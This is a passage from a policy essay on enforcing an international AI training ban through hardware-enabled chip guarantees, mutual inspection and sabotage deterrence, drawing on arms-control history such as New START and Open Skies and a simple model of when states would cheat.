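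Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing the finished devices to customers at random. If a state arranged to compromise 1,000 devices and bought a fifth of the total supply, it would expect to receive only about 200 of the compromised ones. To get more, it would have to corrupt the distribution as well as the factory, or compromise many more devices and run a greater risk of discovery.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

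Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement that could use these devices. Under a verification-based agreement, chips can run anything, and states use the chips' guarantee processors to prove they have followed the rules. A data centre would prove that it had trained no forbidden model by producing signed records of all its jobs and showing that they accounted for its whole capacity. A state could refuse to provide the records, but other states would take the refusal as a warning and might retaliate.

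Under a ruleset-based agreement, the devices block whatever the rules forbid, and the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Unlike an operating licence, a ruleset built into the devices can hold every party to the same predictable limits.

Verification is easier to build than hardware limits and gives governments less new power, since it can't switch off a chip. But it leaves enforcement to other states, which may be unwilling or unable to punish the United States or China. It also fails for chips that a government falsely reports lost, whereas a built-in cap would still limit those chips at a secret site.

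A ruleset would also require less surveillance of chip owners. Davidad originally envisioned devices so reliable that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, considers this unrealistic for the first generations. Untested devices would not justify that much trust, so inspectors would still need a register of owners and occasional access to the devices to check for tampering.

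Either kind of agreement would have to cover nearly all AI chips. If only the main commercial data centres had flexHEGs, a developer willing to break the rules could move to chips without them.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on rules built into chips, because a state that escaped the rules could gain a longer lead over rivals whose chips were still locked. They also describe a mixture, in which the hardware blocks the most dangerous training and developers prove that their other powerful models have passed safety tests. An AI ban could combine the two methods by building its FLOP cap into the chips and using verification for permitted exceptions such as medical systems.

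### The baseline ruleset and the ratchet

A ruleset that binds everyone also gives great power to whoever writes it. The baseline ruleset and the ratchet would limit this power by making part of the ruleset permanent.

A baseline of permitted uses would stay in force even if the approvers let the current rules expire. A device might allow any computation once it had confirmed that it was part of a small cluster with a slow network connection. Aarne and Petrie would limit the cluster to roughly the size that a malicious group could assemble anyway from consumer chips. The baseline could also cover models that the authorities had permanently signed as safe. The approvers then couldn't censor small models or threaten to shut down a hospital's approved system.

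The baseline would be permanent, so mistakes in it would be hard to correct. It would also become more dangerous as training methods improved. If it allowed clusters of 16 H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft, one such cluster would initially need two years to match a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, it would need only about 27 days after three years.

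The simplest way to build a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter, is to make updates optional, because owners would install a new ruleset only if it allowed them to do more. The approvers could then never require chips to report to a government or tighten the limits to hurt a rival. But they also could not make owners fix a security flaw.

Aarne and Petrie imagine a ratchet being useful after a major AI accident. Governments might begin by forbidding all large computations, then permit particular kinds as they learned which were safe. Such a ban would need to start with a very low limit because training methods are likely to improve. For the limit to be as strict after five years as 10^24 FLOP is today, it would have to start at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval.

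The ratchet protects chip owners from approvers who want to tighten the rules, but an enforcer that wanted to escape a ban would try to loosen them. It could propose an exception for "safety research" that was open to every laboratory in principle, though only its own had enough chips to use it. The ratchet would make that exception permanent. The baseline ruleset is safer for a ban than the ratchet, as long as the baseline covers only small clusters.

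### Where the limits would still be unequal

Chips made before the agreement would have no flexHEG, and most of the largest collections belong to American and Chinese companies. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of these chips, recalling some to add the device, and monitoring the rest. They expect the census to find most of the chips, but doubt anyone could prove that a government had no secret data centre.

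If a ban keeps its limit at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand old H100s will be enough to break that limit for as long as they work. *Technical Options* estimates that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, but that estimate applies to ordinary competition and does not carry over to a ban.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about such leftovers because they expect the best legal models to keep improving, which would help governments defend themselves against models trained illegally on small clusters. A ban would remove this reassurance by stopping the legal models from improving.

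States that make their own chips could also leave the agreement gradually, as other states could not, by starting to produce chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie expect that rival states would have time to react. At present, no country can make the most advanced chips alone, and an agreement could try to keep it that way by spreading the factories and their suppliers across several blocs. The most important test is China, which has its own chip industry.

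An equal cap on each training run does not give states equal capabilities, either. A state with ten times as many chips can perform ten times as many legal runs, and can run more copies of its existing models to search for better training methods. Aarne and Petrie consider limiting each state's total computing capacity as a remedy. This would require good records of chip sales rather than flexHEGs, but the United States would have to give up much of its lead.

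Finally, some rules depend on facts a chip cannot measure. The same computation can find a flaw in a bank's software for an engineer trying to repair it or a thief trying to exploit it. A drone's chip performs much the same work whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. People would have to judge such cases, so a ban that relied on these rules would give discretion back to the enforcers. Hardware limits are best suited to simple quantities such as FLOP.

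### Prototypes, funding and law in late 2026

The devices that *Technical Options* described in April 2025 were far from a complete flexHEG. One prototype measured a chip's power use in fine detail. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were using security features in existing processors to produce signed records of how a developer had trained a model. Such records can show which software ran on the chips, but they don't prevent the owner from running other software. Nvidia's version of these features was still an early release and covered only a single server.

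*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of security, machine learning and policy researchers, also treats the field as unfinished. It lists possible attacks and open research questions for every mechanism it discusses.

*Technical Options* aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Its own estimates, shown in the table, suggest that the 2027 target was too optimistic. The last column assumes that serious work on each option begins in January 2027.

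| What would be ready | Time needed | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosures for existing data centres | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 |
| A complete system, if it fits existing hardware easily | 2–4 years | 2029–2031 |
| Devices built into new chips that have displaced older ones | 3.7–7.9 years | late 2030 to late 2034 |

The longest estimate combines the one to four years needed to change the leading chip designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips take to become uncompetitive. Under a ban, old chips would stay dangerous even after that, so late 2034 may be too early. The enclosure in the first row would suit a verification-based agreement but could not enforce a cap against a state willing to break it openly.

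Most of the known funding has gone to research. ARIA, a British government agency, commissioned the three-part study of flexHEGs that includes *Technical Options*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) invited proposals to show that the devices were feasible and recommended that applicants read the interim report by Petrie and colleagues.

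*Technical Options* estimates that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want governments to back an open research programme. They argue that the same technology would protect trade secrets and make it safer to export AI chips, so companies and governments might pay for it even without an agreement to restrict AI.

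The United States is closer to requiring security measures on AI chips, but only for exports. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill. That bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

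News reports differ on what the act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes mandatory location verification, while ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), helps explain the difference. It requires a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the act becoming law, but periodic inspections at the customer's site would count as one.

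Accounts also conflict on whether chipmakers can meet the tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

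Showing where a chip is would be much easier than counting the FLOP behind a model or surviving an attack by a state. The act could still help by creating a market for more secure chips, and it directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. However, the requirement that Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not apply to chips that stay in American data centres.

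## The case that no agreed check can bind the strongest states

The United States is close to requiring security measures on the AI chips it sells abroad, but not on those it keeps at home. This is what sceptics of agreed checks would expect, because they doubt that inspection, shared keys or hardware limits can bind a state strong enough to refuse them. Some think only a rival's power can restrain a great power. Others worry more about the controls themselves, because a government that can switch off chips to enforce a ban can also switch them off to win a trade dispute. The two main enforcers might also agree to stop checking each other.

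### Sabotage instead of a treaty

The best-known proposal to rely on rival power comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium on AI development as unworkable. It argues that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that neither side could verify that the other had stopped, so each would carry on in secret for fear that the other was doing the same. It concludes that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

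Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with espionage, then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with hackers and then with missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. The final step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

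They also argue that the target could do little to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still attack it.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not depend on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear calculation. Suppose a country would gain V by disarming its rival in a first strike. The strike costs I to launch and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, retaliation does damage D to the attacker. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With a 10% chance of success, a launch cost of 1 and retaliation damage of 100, V would have to exceed 910.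 Without retaliation, V would only have to exceed 10.

According to the paper, a race to build AI with human-level abilities offers no such protection. The winner would be too dominant for its rivals to hit back, and they would also suffer if it lost control of its AI. Rivals therefore have to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM means pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

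### What sabotage would do about an enforcer that cheats

One clear advantage of sabotage over the procedures in the MIRI draft agreement is that it requires no vote. If the United States started a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, China would have about twelve days to corrupt it, and could do so without the Executive Council's consent or evidence that would convince a third country. Article XII of the MIRI draft already permits sabotage and strikes based on credible evidence. The draft differs from Hendrycks and colleagues less over the use of force than over how much a treaty can add to it.

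The threat of attack would probably not deter small violations. The clearest threat Hendrycks and colleagues describe is against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A training run just above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP falls far short of that, and some models that people could legally keep using took more computation to train. China would be very unlikely to attack an American data centre to prevent one more model of that size. The United States could therefore move past the limit in steps too small to be worth fighting over.

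Saboteurs also have to find their target, and a thousand H100s in an undeclared building are much harder to find than the enormous data centres that make today's AI companies vulnerable. Most states have no means of sabotaging a superpower, so MAIM would do very little for them if the United States and China cheated together.

The main published criticism, made by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that rivals can't see each other's progress clearly enough to know when to strike. Spies can count chips and data centres but may find no physical sign of a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had improved its algorithms. A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence, or it could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service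 and attack by mistake. Each side would know that the other might act on bad information, which would give both a reason to strike first.

A ban would remove some of this uncertainty. Arnold describes an open race, where many laboratories train large models and spies have to guess which ones are dangerous. Under a ban, any very large unapproved training run would be a violation, and inspectors would know where most of the chips are. But secret work on algorithms would be as hard to detect as before.

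Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, and his colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, even if spies saw everything. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a state would gain nine times as much from winning as it would lose from a failed attempt. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If rivals added enough penalties to make the loss from failure equal the gain from winning, the threshold would fall to 50%.

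Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and the protection would reveal its intentions. This answer is reasonable for a project that takes years, but less convincing for an enforcer under a ban, which may already have all the chips it needs and would only have to repurpose them.

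Another objection is that rivals may have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, has argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage can deter as nuclear weapons do, partly because the victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage deters no matter who carries it out. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend attacks that look like ordinary bugs, which can't serve as a warning if the victim doesn't realize it was attacked.

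*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such standoff would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that it should not last for decades. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, but this again raises the question of who would verify the restraint.

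Hendrycks and colleagues want agreed checks too. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, including automated review of a site's code, and they suggest "joint off-switches". They argue that checks must be backed by power, which is a much weaker claim than that checks cannot work.

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar position from the opposite direction. They suggest that each bloc could hold the power to disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing an operating licence, and describe the result as a less explosive variant of MAIM. The veto would be meant to let a lagging state press the leaders to slow down or share their technology, though they don't expect states to use it regularly.

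### Objections to a remote off switch

Critics of remote shut-off fear that kind of pressure. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It points out that the chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. A mistaken or malicious shutdown could therefore hurt people who have nothing to do with AI development.

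Nvidia has a commercial reason to object to chips that Washington can disable, since foreign customers may avoid them. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, even location tracking led China's cybersecurity regulator to question the company about whether such features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies.

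American critics of the Chip Security Act make a related complaint. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, which might check what a chip is running, slow it down or switch it off. Supporters call this a misreading. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch. Both can be right, because the bill can order a study of such safeguards without requiring them.

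Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsored the act, plans to propose next year that advanced chips need operating licences, which each chip would have to verify before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The current bill would only show where a diverted chip had gone. His plan is far from becoming law, but it suggests that critics are right to expect tracking to lead to calls for control.

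Nvidia accepts tracking when it runs the system. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company will require some specialist AI data centres outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

Civil-liberties groups have fought a similar scheme before. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting the government decode them with legal authorisation. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others opposed the chip as a surveillance tool, and splitting the key did little to reassure them because both agencies belonged to the executive branch. In 1994 the researcher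 Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan collapsed within a few years.

An off switch for AI chips would also affect people who never voted for the government holding it. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can accept the United States being able to shut chips down remotely. A state that bought its chips from American companies might lose its hospitals' AI systems in a tariff dispute.

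Aarne and Petrie reply that governments will impose oversight anyway. They argue that nobody will build anything like flexHEGs until major governments believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments that believe this will intervene. The US already controls and monitors chip exports. Shared devices could make such oversight more private, more transparent and less dependent on one country. Aarne and Petrie would also put the controls only on specialised AI chips, never on personal phones or computers, and have states protect against abuse in national law or even their constitutions.

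Shared control is milder than a switch held by one country. But even if governments would act anyway, the devices would make it much easier for them. To close ten thousand foreign data centres today, the United States would have to persuade, sanction or attack dozens of countries. If it controlled a licence system, it could close them by no longer signing their licences.

The safest answer is to use devices that only verify, with no switch. Aarne and Petrie point out that chip owners could then see what they were proving and refuse an illegal demand. But if the United States or China refused a legitimate demand, the ban would again depend on the power of rival states.

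### When the two enforcers stop checking each other

Sabotage, like mutual inspection and mutual vetoes, would be no safeguard if the United States and China decided to build superintelligence together.

The project might even look respectable, since Aarne and Petrie list a shared international project for all frontier AI as one way to preserve the balance of power. They think vetoes or technology sharing could lead to something similar. A country left outside would have trouble telling such a project from collusion.

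Full collusion would be hard to sustain, though, because each partner would have to trust the other not to copy the model and push ahead alone, when betrayal might bring permanent dominance. A quieter bargain seems more likely. For example, American inspectors could stop asking about one Chinese military site if Chinese inspectors did the same for an American site. This would require very little trust and no joint project or written agreement. Each government's own exemption would give it a reason to keep the other's secret.

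Treaties between two states have rarely given anyone else the job of inspecting. The evidence comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of arms control agreements and invited about 60 people to work with it for two days in April 2026. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts 99 ways of verifying compliance from the database by who inspects and whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral. It also uses the database's coding of how much access inspectors get and what each check is for, such as an initial declaration or a challenge.

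In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), the states inspected each other. The share was 53% in multilateral agreements (about 20 of 38). A body created by the treaty did the inspecting in another 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the same 99 mechanisms as Chennery and colleagues but attributes them to 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference. Both calculate their percentages from mechanisms, so the difference does not affect the percentages, which match.

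Institutional inspectors also did most of the confrontational work, carrying out nine of the 13 challenge verifications although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. Nine of the 21 institutional mechanisms were challenge verifications, compared with four of the 78 in which states inspected each other.

The two teams draw different advice from this. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and prepare an international inspectorate for later. If they mean that each government should oversee its own laboratories, an enforcer of a ban would be checking its own side. The 58 bilateral mechanisms don't support that arrangement, because in them one state inspected another.

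Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate with its own monitoring network, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked odd. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. The same reasoning applies when the suspect is itself a great power, and even more when two great powers are suspects.

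The counts don't measure whether a mechanism worked. A right to inspect that no state has ever used can count as much as the 13 years that American monitors spent outside Votkinsk. The 99 mechanisms also aren't independent of each other. They average about three per agreement, and American and Soviet negotiators carried provisions over from one treaty to the next, so the 95% may reflect a few decisions. That figure is also partly true by definition, since a treaty between two states has no third party to supply inspectors.

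Counting clauses can also hide who carries the burden, as it would with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which some states face more inspection than others. It cannot measure collusion either, because two governments that agreed to overlook each other's violations would not write that into the treaty. These figures therefore cannot show whether having parties inspect each other makes such bargains more common.

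### Outside inspectors, a third key and published findings

The most direct remedy for a quiet bargain is to add an inspector from a third state. If a Brazilian or Swiss inspector joined each pair of American and Chinese inspectors under the MIRI draft, someone whose country had no exemption to protect would witness every violation the pair overlooked.

How that inspector is chosen matters a great deal. The 1953 Korean armistice assigned Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to check that neither side brought in new kinds of weapons. Each side had nominated two of these countries, their inspectors often split along the same lines, and the inspections ended in 1956. For an AI ban, the technical body could draw inspectors by lot from all the other parties and let a host reject only a few.

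Inspectors' pay would be a weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hoped to work for a company they were inspecting would have a reason not to upset it.

Giving a bloc of smaller states one of the keys would go further, because the bloc could stop a run instead of just reporting it. But small states find it hard to keep saying no. In 2008 the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, to permit nuclear trade with India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others resisted in August but gave way in September, after changes to the text and heavy American lobbying.

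Washington and Beijing could also get around the key by using chips without the lock. The bloc would be stronger if it included the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could withhold the machines and chips that a joint project would need. Withholding them would slow the project's growth over several years but would not affect the chips it already had.

Publishing inspection findings requires less of small states, because none of them has to resist pressure from a superpower. An AI agreement could go further than Open Skies did with its images by sending inspection results and automatic alarms to all parties simultaneously. Two enforcers could not then hide a finding by agreeing to ignore it. They could still tamper with the data, since the electricity readings and chip records would come from their own territory. Other states would need independent evidence, such as commercial satellite images,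 to compare with the official figures.

Publication would also bring other powers into the standoff. Russia, Britain, France and India have their own intelligence services and nuclear weapons, and would learn of a joint project while they might still be able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best AI. The inspectorate would therefore have to check an alarm quickly, before a frightened government acted on a faulty meter reading.

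## What happens when an enforcer cheats or leaves

The proposed checks differ most in how they leave the honest parties after an enforcer cheats or leaves. The United States and Russia have both abandoned mutual inspection in recent years, so there are real examples of how it ends.

### The slow end of New START inspections

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. The US State Department declared Russia in violation of the treaty the following January.

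In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He argued that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. By then no American had inspected a Russian base for almost three years, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* dates the end of inspections to the suspension.

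Putin promised to keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, and Russia continued to announce its missile test launches under an older agreement. The United States retaliated. It stopped sharing its half-yearly data in March 2023, and in June it stopped sharing most notifications and all telemetry.

Russia lost little from the suspension except its view of American bases. The United States could no longer count the warheads on a missile, which satellites cannot do. In its report for 2024, the State Department could therefore say only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year.

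In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He complained that day that it was "badly negotiated" and "being grossly violated", according to DW, and asked for a modernised replacement.

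Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Each country now relies on its own intelligence to check the other. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says in The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that American intelligence can tell whether Russia is breaking its promises. It probably can detect a large build-up. But the two countries also lost the joint commission that handled disputes and their pledge not to interfere with each other's satellites, so intelligence may become less reliable.

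The United States let the treaty lapse mainly because of China, which was not a party to it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when the United States faced several, according to RFE/RL. China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times, and China refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia have made cuts. An AI ban enforced by the United States and China could fail in the same way if a country outside it started catching up.

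Talks since then have achieved little. American officials met Russian and then Chinese counterparts in Geneva in late February, according to Reuters, cited by Fakti.bg. On 20 October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States on the subject, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The article appeared in Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and the agreement remains unconfirmed elsewhere.

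Restarting inspections would also take people and money. The Federation of American Scientists notes that cuts at the State Department and two other agencies have left the United States with less capacity to carry out a new agreement, even if one were politically possible.

### Two exits from Open Skies

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies, and left that November. It accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and of refusing flights near the Georgian border. Many European governments shared these complaints but wanted to keep the treaty.

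When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, it lost its flights over Russia and its say in how the treaty worked. It could manage without the flights because its satellites took better pictures. Its allies lost more, because American flights had supplied many of the images of Russia that every party could request. Russia also had an advantage for a while, because it could still fly over Europe and photograph American bases there.

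Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise not to pass images to Washington and to keep allowing flights over American bases. Their answers did not satisfy it, and it left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. Russia gave up its own flights over Europe, and countries without spy satellites lost the right to collect their own evidence by photographing Russian territory from the air. They could still buy commercial satellite images or ask the Americans for intelligence.

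Neither country suffered a serious penalty for leaving. The exits did the most harm to the states with the weakest intelligence services, and those states could not stop them. Most parties to an AI ban run by two superpowers would be in the same position.

### A closed gate as a warning

Supporters of mutual inspection can reply that a host cannot expel inspectors secretly. Everyone else would see the expulsion and could prepare in case the host breaks the ban. This is an advantage over a check that fails without anyone noticing.

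The Russian case shows why the warning may be hard to interpret. Russia first stopped admitting inspectors because of a pandemic and then kept them out because of a war, and neither reason implied that it was hiding missiles. Suppose other states think there is a 10% chance that an AI enforcer is cheating. Suppose also that in any year, a cheating enforcer has a 50% chance of expelling inspectors, and an honest one has a 5% chance of expelling them over an unrelated quarrel. After an expulsion, the chance that the enforcer is cheating is (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%. That would justify alarm, but few governments would attack a nuclear power on those odds.

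An agreement could make the warning clearer by requiring a host to switch off its large clusters whenever inspectors were absent, whatever the reason. An honest government facing an emergency could comply, and satellites could help confirm that a big site had stopped giving off heat. If every cheating host refused to switch off but only one in ten honest hosts refused, a refusal after an expulsion would raise the probability that the host was cheating to about 92%.

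The other enforcers would also have to act much faster than countries have over nuclear weapons, because an enforcer with a large data centre could break an AI ban's training limit within hours. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. The punishment for cheating took five years and ended up freeing both countries from the limits.

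### When one party escapes the hardware limits

Hardware limits would still bind a president who renounced the ban, unless the president's engineers had already found a way around them. Such an escape is called one-sided circumvention if the limits still restrain the other parties.

Aarne and Petrie consider this the more worrying way for an agreement based on rulesets to fail. Breaking into chips one at a time would be slow, because someone would have to defeat each enclosure by hand. A flaw in the software or firmware could be much worse, since a state might use it to release very many chips at once.

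Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other states, and all three must sign any new ruleset. In January, American engineers find a flaw that frees 100,000 H100s from the training limit. The United States says nothing and starts training. In March, the approvers prepare a routine security update that happens to close the flaw, so the United States invents an objection and withholds its signature. China and the bloc extend the old ruleset to keep their chips working, which also keeps the flaw open.

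In May, Chinese intelligence discovers the American project. China could try to catch up, but its chips would still stop at 10^24 FLOP. Raising that limit would require a new ruleset signed by the United States, which would refuse. The signature requirement, meant to give the United States a fair say over the rules, now lets it hold its rivals back.

The situation would be worse if every extension also needed an American signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver that had escaped the limits could refuse to sign anything, and its rivals' chips would then lock when their ruleset expired while its own kept running.

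China could look for the same flaw, make new chips without the device or bring old ones out of storage. If this took six months, the freed American chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, 1,600 times the limit. Under an agreement that relied on verification alone, Chinese chips would have no lock to remove. If China noticed the violation and responded within a week, the Americans would have a head start of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

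One remedy would be to let a majority of approvers lift the limit if somebody escaped it. China and the bloc could then respond at once, but they could also falsely claim an escape to remove a limit they disliked. Even if they used the clause honestly, the ban would end. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many important states.

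### When cheating is worth the risk

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would do better to keep an agreement than to break it. Two equal powers have agreed to limit AI. Either can cheat in secret, and once the other finds out, both race without limits. The model has four terms:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, a state values victory one and a half times as much as the present balance of power.
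- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that cheated first goes on to win, provided the race does not end in catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A cheat therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P(doom), and the cheat then wins. Multiplying these probabilities by the value of winning gives the expected value of cheating. Cooperation is worth 1, so the agreement is stable if

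U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and 1 divided by 1.35 is 0.74. Cheating would therefore make sense only if a state believed its chance of winning was above 74%. They think verification could detect cheating quickly enough to make such confidence very unlikely.

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 1/(2 × 0.9), or 56%, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. If P(doom) were also a third, the limit would rise to 75%. The table shows this limit, which is the highest chance of winning at which a state would still cooperate.

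| Value of winning | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | always cooperates |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | always cooperates |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 83% |

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about preserving its position would put it near 1, while one that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth equally would put it between 2 and 10. Their 10% risk figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, and that states would not bother with an agreement if they thought the risk was very low.

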